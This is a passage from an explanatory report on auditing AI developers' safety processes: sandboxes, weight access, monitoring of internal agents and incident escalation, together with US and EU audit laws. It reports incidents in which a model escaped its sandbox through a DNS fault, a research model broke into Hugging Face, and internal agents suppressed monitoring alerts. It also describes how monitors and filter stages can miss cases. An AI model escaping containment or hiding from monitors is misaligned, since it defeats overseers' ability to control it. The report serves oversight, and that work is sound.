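At the faster pace, auditors would have to return about every 11 days to keep their findings current 90% of the time. This estimate is rough because it rests on only five gaps between releases. With so few gaps, the 95% range for the share of the time that yearly audit findings would be current runs from about 7% to 40%, though even 40% would be poor.

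Unscheduled reviews, which Gomez and colleagues recommend for shocks the audit plan did not foresee, are also too slow for this pace of releases. If a new model comes out every 53 days on average, there is a 55% to 65% chance that another will come out before a review of six to eight weeks ends. Planned audits have a similar problem. The sample plan in their paper has one audit of 80 to 100 working days in each of three quarters, and about five releases would fall in those three quarters.

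However, releases are only a proxy for material changes, and counting them can overstate or understate how much has changed. A smaller, cheaper model might go through the same approval process and sit in the same secure storage as its predecessor. The audit's findings about both would still hold, and the 15% estimate would be far too pessimistic.

Other changes never appear on a release calendar. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes around an unchanged model, such as when staff give it a new tool or loosen a filter. They also warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the flagship product and misses riskier models elsewhere in the company. OpenAI had not released the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 September, 17 days after the last of the six releases, another model in training escaped its sandbox through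 a fault in the settings for DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses.

A developer would better estimate how fast each safety process changes by counting changes in that process's own records, such as network changes for sandboxes and new accounts for access to model weights. It could then decide how often to audit each process based on how fast it changes.

### An audit plan for five processes

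Take an invented developer that releases about seven models a year and employs six internal auditors. The board wants assurance about five processes. A first version of the plan might look like this:

| Process | Risk | Main test | Interval | Trigger for an extra audit | Conclusion lapses when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release approval | Leaders release a model despite an unresolved warning | Read every approval file, and check that the released model is the one staff tested | Each release; whole process yearly | New release rules or a new decision-maker | The rules change, or after 12 months |
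| Evaluation sandboxes | An agent reaches the internet or other agents | Try to get out by every known route, including in suppliers' sandboxes | Automatically every day; by hand every three months | New supplier, or a model much better at hacking | The network changes, a more capable model goes in, or after 3 months |
| Access to model weights | Someone steals a model, or an agent copies one | Compare accounts with staff lists, and try to smuggle out a dummy file | Accounts daily; the rest every six months | New data centre, reorganisation or attempted theft | Weights turn up in an unlisted place, or after 6 months |
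| Monitoring of internal agents | An agent misbehaves unseen | Compare computing records with monitoring logs, and stage misbehaviour | Logs daily; staged cases for each new version | New tools for agents, or a case the monitor missed | The monitor or main agent model changes, or after 3 months |
| Incident escalation | Staff see a warning and let the work continue | Hold surprise drills, and trace every severe alert to its outcome | Drills monthly; interviews every six months | A severe incident or a new on-call team | Staff fail a drill, a third of them leave, or after 6 months |

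#### Release approval

Seven approvals a year are few enough that the auditors should read them all and judge how good each decision was. Gomez and colleagues suggest looking for occasions when the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a release. The auditors should also look for cases where managers overruled their safety advisers, and read the managers' reasons.

An auditor can compare the digital fingerprints of the tested and released models in minutes. This can reveal that a team changed the model after the safety tests, which is easy to miss when the approval file looks complete.

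#### Evaluation sandboxes

OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from (OpenAI). An internal auditor at a company with such a programme does not need to build another. It may be more useful to deliberately open a small, harmless gap in the isolation controls and see whether, and how quickly, the programme finds it.

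The test also has to cover unusual routes out of the sandbox. An auditor who only tried to open web pages might have passed the sandbox that failed in September, because the way out was DNS. Anthropic's incidents began in an environment run by an outside firm, so the auditors need a contract that lets them test suppliers' sandboxes too.

#### Access to model weights

This process may change more slowly than the others, so a deep audit every six months could be enough if software compares the accounts every day. The auditors could also pick 59 grants of access at random from those made since the last audit and check that each had a valid reason.

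An audit that only counts accounts would miss copies of the weights, which a developer may keep in several data centres, on researchers' machines and with customers that run their own versions. The auditors should start from storage and network records, which may reveal copies that nobody listed. Rapid hiring is a reason to repeat the audit early, since Gomez and colleagues note that a growing workforce brings new teams that may depart from established procedures.

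#### Monitoring of internal agents

Auditors of an AI monitor can create their own test cases, whereas auditors of welding permits must wait for enough jobs to happen before they have a sample. On the day a new version of the monitor goes live, auditors can insert 59 staged examples of misbehaviour. If the monitor catches all 59, the auditors can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of cases like those. This largely solves the problem of versions that are replaced before anyone can test them.

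Staged cases only test how well the monitor catches cases like those. It may catch 59 crude attempts to copy a file and miss one subtle attempt to mislead a researcher. Some of the staged cases should come from real incidents, and someone outside the monitoring team should write the others.

The auditors must also find agents that no monitor covers. Every agent uses computing power, so a run that appears in the computing records but not in the monitoring logs needs an explanation.

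#### Incident escalation

OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. An auditor can time that, but it is harder to find out whether a tired engineer would give the command at three in the morning, when stopping would interrupt an expensive run and the alert might be a false alarm. The closest an auditor can get is a surprise drill that staff cannot tell from a real alert.

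The auditors should also check what happens to people who stop a run unnecessarily. If a false alarm earns them a reprimand, the next engineer will hesitate, whatever the written rule is.

#### Can six auditors do all this?

Six auditors working 200 days a year have 1,200 days between them. If the planned work takes 720 days and maintaining the automated tests takes another 200, 280 days remain, which is enough for seven extra audits of 40 days each. At 90 days per audit, auditing all five processes in full after each release would take about 3,150 days a year and require 16 auditors.

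Most of the benefit of retesting after changes depends on noticing them. If a sandbox changed materially every 53 days, audits every three months would keep findings current 48% of the time. This would rise to about 88% if auditors also learned of every change immediately and retested within a week, but only to about 63% if they learned of half the changes. The head of internal audit may therefore gain more from access to the network team's change log than from hiring another auditor.

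The plan should change during the year. Professional guidance recommends reviewing the risks behind it at least quarterly, and Gomez and colleagues note that this takes few resources, mainly the time of the head of internal audit. Monthly reviews would make sense at this developer. Each should include at least one question about what the plan leaves out, since all five rows come from known dangers.

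### Objections to continuous auditing

Automating the daily tests in this plan would be a form of continuous auditing. Gomez and colleagues consider it valuable for controls that change quickly, but also the most technically demanding and least mature option. It requires upfront funding, engineers to maintain it and skills that internal auditors often lack. It also gathers sensitive data in one place, which would attract thieves.

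#### The burden on safety staff

Continuous auditing should take work off busy engineers, because software can collect logs that auditors would otherwise have to request from them, but it can also burden reviewers with too many alerts. Suppose software checks 10,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and flags that one along with 1% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then receive about 101 alerts, of which only one is real. At 15 minutes each, checking them takes about 25 hours a day, or the full working time of more than three people, and those people will soon expect every alert to be false.

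OpenAI filters its alerts in stages. Probes first flag suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity, then other models review its reasoning and actions, and finally investigative agents, which can read the whole record, decide whether to refer the case to a person (Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*). This saves staff time, but every stage can discard a real problem. If each of three stages forwards 95% of the real problems it receives, about 86% reach a person. The auditors should randomly sample the cases the filters dismissed, because nobody else will review them.

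Safety staff may also have to answer the same questions for internal auditors, embedded evaluators and regulators. Schuett recommends that assurance providers coordinate their work and share information, partly because uncoordinated reports can exhaust a board and still leave gaps. It is better for auditors to share documents and logs freely but repeat a few of the important interviews. Sharing interview records would save time, but an evasive answer would mislead every auditor who relied on it.

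#### Tools that need auditing

If software audits the controls, someone has to audit that software, and then perhaps the tool that checks it. Gomez and colleagues call this a potential "infinite regress". The concern is practical for an AI developer because OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts.

The regress can stop at a test that a person can check by hand. Each day, an auditor could insert one known violation into the records at an unpredictable time and confirm that an alert arrives. If none does, the auditor knows that the tool has failed, rather than that there was nothing to report. The auditor should keep the list of inserted cases somewhere the agents cannot reach. The daily test shows that the tool still raises alerts, but not that it recognises every kind of violation, so the plan also includes staged cases by different authors.

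Internal auditors can run small tests, but the security or safety team should build and run the main monitoring system so that the auditors never judge their own work.

#### Alerts in place of judgement

The most serious objection to automated monitoring is that managers may take a screen with no warnings as proof that all is well. Software is good at checking questions with clear answers, such as whether a departed employee still has access, but it cannot settle whether a company was right to release a model or whether a polite meeting discouraged someone from raising a doubt. Those questions may get less attention because they don't appear on the screen.

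In the sandbox failure of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. The system's designers had not seen this case before, unlike the Hugging Face incident used in the replay. But this is only one success, and nobody outside the company can say how many breaches the system has missed.

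After the alert, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and someone had to judge that the pause was worthwhile. An internal auditor could ask who made that decision, what they knew, who disagreed, and what evidence persuaded them that it was safe to restart. The board may learn more about the next emergency from a quarterly conversation with those people than from many more automated checks.

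## What do laws and agreements require of AI safety audits?

As of December 2026, frontier AI developers in the United States can still choose whether to let an outsider audit their safety processes. For large developers that will change in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. California and New York make developers publish information about their safety work, but don't require an auditor to check it. The other main measures are voluntary or still before Congress:

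| Measure | What it asks for | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly outside audit of compliance, with an assessment of internal controls | Law; audits start in 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Disclosure only | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure only | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, commitment 8 | Internal assurance to the board, and external assurance where appropriate | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance with binding law |
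| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal force |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A yearly outside audit, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers | A bill that one of its sponsors is rewriting |

The three state laws all require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* identifies the yearly audit as the notable difference between them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but California's lawmakers removed this requirement before passing the bill.

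Disclosure still helps an auditor, because a published framework provides criteria and makes it harder for a company to claim later that it never meant to do what it promised. The laws are so similar that a developer can write one framework for all three states. OpenAI has done this, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, and it endorsed the Illinois bill, including its provisions on audits.

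### What an Illinois audit covers

SB 315 requires audits of developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Their frameworks must describe how they handle ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protecting unreleased model weights, responding to incidents, and managing the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight.

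Some summaries make the audit sound broader than it is. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act, but the Act limits the audit to compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10. That section covers the framework, the reports that accompany new models, and the summaries of internal risk that developers send to the state. An auditor could therefore leave out the duty to report incidents to the state (section 15) and protection for whistleblowers (section 20). The auditor would still have to check how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because that is one of the ten matters the framework covers.

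The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out the rules. An auditor could reasonably use this clause to find out who has the authority to stop a test. In June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI advised that a test did not have to stop after a security alert. The clause also mentions contractors, so an auditor would have grounds to examine a testing environment run by an outside firm, like the one behind Anthropic's incidents.

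A more serious gap is that the developer writes the framework. The Illinois General Assembly lists the subjects the framework must address but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer could promise to review its sandboxes once a year, do so, and pass the audit, even if its engineers change the network every week. Perfect compliance would not make the process safe, just as it would not with a permit procedure that never requires officers to look for other work nearby.

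### How much evidence is enough?

SB 315 sets no sample size and doesn't specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any "material deviations", but SB 315 defines neither term.

Counting kept commitments can be a poor test of substantial compliance. If a developer kept 97 of the 100 commitments in its framework, but one of the three it broke was a promise to stop any test in which a model reaches the internet, that failure could matter more than the 97 successes. An auditor can deal with this by agreeing in advance which commitments are critical and treating a breach of any of them as material.

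The developer has a reason to argue for a generous definition, because it can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework even if the failure isn't material. The audit report could become evidence against the developer. Illinois bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and bars developers from tying payment to the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's usual system. The Act doesn't define a financial interest either, so it is unclear whether a consulting firm that helps sell a developer's products could audit that developer.

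#### Access and working papers

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The Act doesn't expressly mention interviews or tests of live systems. An auditor who relied only on documents might satisfy the wording of the access rule without learning whether tired staff respond to an alert at night.

Developers may also make auditors work on their premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions help protect secrets that could otherwise be stolen from an auditor's laptop, but they could also leave the auditor with few records of what was tested. That would make the audit hard to check later. Inspectors of financial audits, for example, rely mainly on working papers. One solution would be for the auditor to keep full notes in a sealed archive at the company, which the company could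 not alter.

#### What are "generally accepted auditing standards"?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They include procedures for confirming a bank balance, but none for testing whether an AI agent can escape from a sandbox.

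General assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 are a better fit, because they cover many subjects other than accounts. ISAE 3000 requires criteria that are clear and complete enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent judgements. A commitment to "apply appropriate safeguards" would probably fail that test. The auditor would have to ask the developer, before starting, which safeguards it considers appropriate, or report that the commitment is too vague to audit.

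Auditors can carry out an Illinois audit without an agreed standard for AI safety, because they can follow an existing standard for how to audit and check the developer against its own framework. But they can then determine only whether the developer did what it promised, and someone else has to judge whether those promises were good enough.

SB 315 partly makes up for its vagueness by requiring the report to explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. A reader could then tell if the auditor had only read policies and interviewed managers, without testing anything. The report must also name the staff involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature.

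### Which version of the framework?

An Illinois developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Illinois General Assembly did not specify which version the auditor should use if the framework changes during the year, as Anthropic's did in February 2026.

Suppose a framework requires two senior people to approve every test of a model's hacking ability. In March the company runs a test with one approval, and in June it removes the requirement. An auditor would find the breach by checking each month's practices against the version of the framework in force that month, but would miss it by comparing only December's practices with December's framework.

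The second approach fits the Act better because the duty to comply with the framework is continuous. But it takes more work, because the auditor needs enough cases from each version. The report should at least state the dates each version was in force and how many cases the auditor tested under it.

The Act also requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer that hired its auditor in December 2028 and received the report six months later could publish it in the middle of 2029, when the evidence in it might be more than a year old. Legislators had already moved the start from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, alongside amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of audits.

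Other parts of SB 315 respond to change faster. Developers must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. But none of these events makes the next audit due sooner, whereas some changes at American nuclear plants trigger extra reviews of emergency preparedness.

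The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody is known to have been hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have to qualify in another way, for example if a model deceived its developer to evade monitoring and this materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Publication and penalties

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. This resembles METR's redaction statements, except that here the developer explains its own redactions.

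The state has no clear right to see the unredacted report. The access clause gives officials the report "with redactions", although another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests. If officials see only the public version, they cannot easily tell whether a redaction hides a vulnerability or an embarrassing finding.

If a developer skips the audit, only the attorney general can seek a penalty, which is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also no more than what Brundage and colleagues estimate a moderate audit costs, so a first-time offender might save as much by skipping the audit as it paid in penalties. Damage to its reputation would probably deter it more, especially if its competitors had all published reports.

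### Assurance to the board in Europe

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts more emphasis on the company's own board. Developers can choose to sign it to show how they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under commitment 8 of its safety chapter, signatories divide up responsibility for overseeing severe risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it.

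The last group tells the board, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. The Code suggests giving this job to someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an internal audit function and, where appropriate, outside assurance. This is close to what Schuett proposed in 2023. It is also broader in one respect than the Illinois audit, because a process can fully follow the framework and still be inadequate.

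The Code is weaker on how thorough and how frequent audits must be. It sets no minimum amount of testing for this assurance and no interval between audits, and it doesn't require companies to make the results public. A company could appoint a head of internal audit with one assistant and argue that this was appropriate for its size.

Signatories must assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think that the framework, or their compliance with it, has been materially undermined. The company decides whether the condition for an earlier assessment has been met.

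Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers and fines give companies a good reason to keep evidence that their processes work, but an evaluation by the Commission is not a regular audit, and the Commission may never examine a particular control.

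### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord that commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Having both an auditor and a committee makes sense, since the auditor's warnings are more likely to lead to action if the committee receives them.

The accord has no legal force, so a company could appoint a friendly auditor, or none, without breaking the law. However, Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, will prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have had an outside safety audit could therefore face a penalty.

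### The federal FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broad draft AI bill that would have required audits of leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July they introduced its safety provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require a compliance audit once a year. If every model release made findings out of date and releases came 53 days apart on average, moving from two audits a year to one would cut the share of time that findings are current from 28% to 15%.

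For the largest developers, the bill would add a second kind of check. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the two levels:

| | Yearly compliance audit | Ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in three years |
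| Who does it | An independent third party | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Main question | Did the developer follow its framework? | Do its framework and practices reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| When | Once a year | Continuing, with access to records at any time |

The federal bill in the second column would fill several gaps in Illinois's requirements. Federal officials, rather than developers, would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the criteria for deciding which changes are material. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend work on the model. The bill would also count any loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt.

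Its standard for "enough" is harder to apply. Risk reduction would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on how well a model's safeguards work and still disagree on whether they are enough, because one expects the model to speed up medical research more than the other does. A developer could also defend weaker safeguards by claiming larger benefits.

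#### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan is now rewriting the bill and may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. She published an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

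Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Any bill the present Congress has not passed by then will lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Who would oversee the auditors?

Illinois requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or hiring people with expertise in frontier AI safety. But no state agency will license them or routinely inspect their work, so an unqualified firm could publish several favourable reports before anyone noticed.

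Voluntary standards cover parts of the problem. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations. It could help an evaluator refuse a rushed assignment, or at least explain to readers why the conditions were poor, but it does not provide a method for auditing a company's release decisions. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Like OSHA's process safety audits, such certification mainly checks whether the organisation has a suitable system and follows it, so it may reveal little about whether a particular sandbox is secure.

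Two California proposals from 2025 covered AI certification and auditing, but neither would itself have required a frontier developer to have an audit. An early version of SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary and would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have let members of the public report misconduct.

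Some researchers want a body modelled on the PCAOB to set standards for AI auditors, inspect their files and penalise poor work. Its inspectors could compare audits of different developers and notice if one audit firm never reported a serious problem. The PCAOB's own findings show that such oversight does not guarantee good audits. The body would also need inspectors who understand frontier AI, and they are scarce.

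The FRONTIER Act would similarly require applicants for an assessor's licence to explain how their methods will keep pace with changes in technology and in the companies they assess. This requirement would not cover those who do the yearly compliance audits. The U.S. House of Representatives text would also require officials to revoke a licence if the assessor's methods became obsolete. That is an unusually direct response to outdated audits, but officials would need to know enough to recognise an obsolete method.

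Assessors could also lose their licence if a model they had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives them a reason to look hard for problems, but it could also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending dozens of minor corrections, which would make the important ones easier for managers to overlook.

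### Should standards come before mandates?

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, objected to SB 315 because these audits had no recognised standards or certified auditors, according to the unsigned blog anintent. The concern is reasonable, because if auditors can choose their own methods, a developer can choose the auditor with the easiest ones, and the public may trust the report as much as an audit of a company's accounts. A bad audit could also protect a developer politically, since its executives could cite the favourable report after an accident.

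Supporters reply that the alternative is for AI companies to "grade their own homework", as Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project put it. They can also argue that firms have little reason to train AI auditors if no developer has to hire them, and that auditors cannot learn which methods work without doing audits.

The history of financial auditing supports both sides. Congress required independent audits of companies offering securities to the public in 1933, before American accountants had adopted formal auditing standards. In 1938 investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had not checked the warehouse stock, because accepted practice did not require it. The profession soon made such checks standard, and by the late 1940s it had adopted general auditing standards. The mandate helped create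 the profession that wrote the rules, but investors relied on inadequate audits in the meantime.

A similar period of learning could be much more dangerous with frontier AI, where a missed problem might kill people. This is a reason to be modest about what early audits can prove, but not necessarily to delay them. Illinois could reduce the risk of false confidence by asking auditors to state their level of assurance on the first page and list what they did not test. It could also publish examples of good and bad audit methods after the first year.

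Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, doesn't want the law to specify verification methods. It argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules. That might happen if verifiers competed to find problems, but developers would hire the verifiers and may prefer those that find fewer. The threat of losing a licence would counter that pressure only if officials were willing to revoke licences.

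### A floor or a ceiling?

A yearly minimum can easily become the norm, as with the NRC's minimum sample sizes. A developer's lawyers will budget for the required audit, but an internal auditor who asks for money to retest a sandbox in June may hear that the company has already met its legal duty.

A legal minimum also helps the internal auditor in a company that would otherwise do nothing, because managers can't lawfully cancel this year's audit to save time before a launch. Whether developers do more than the minimum depends partly on what else the law rewards. For example, if an audit's conclusions lapsed after material changes, a developer that wanted to keep citing a favourable report would have to pay for more than one audit a year.

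Congress could prevent states from requiring more frequent audits than federal law does. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers, and its sponsors aimed this at laws such as SB 315. If the federal audit were yearly, Illinois could not respond to faster releases by requiring one every six months. Trahan's November outline would instead let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

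Industry argues for a single national rule because different state requirements cost money without necessarily making anyone safer. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a December panel that these costs could be especially heavy for smaller companies. That argument is weaker for frontier audits, because the Illinois duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. But several states could still send different auditors to question the same safety staff about the same sandbox.

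Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at the same panel to a proposal to block state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI". Illinois's SB 315 partly addresses both concerns by letting a developer comply through a designated federal law if that law's requirements, including its audits, are at least substantially equivalent. Someone would still have to decide what counts as equivalent, which could be difficult if the federal audits were more frequent but tested less.
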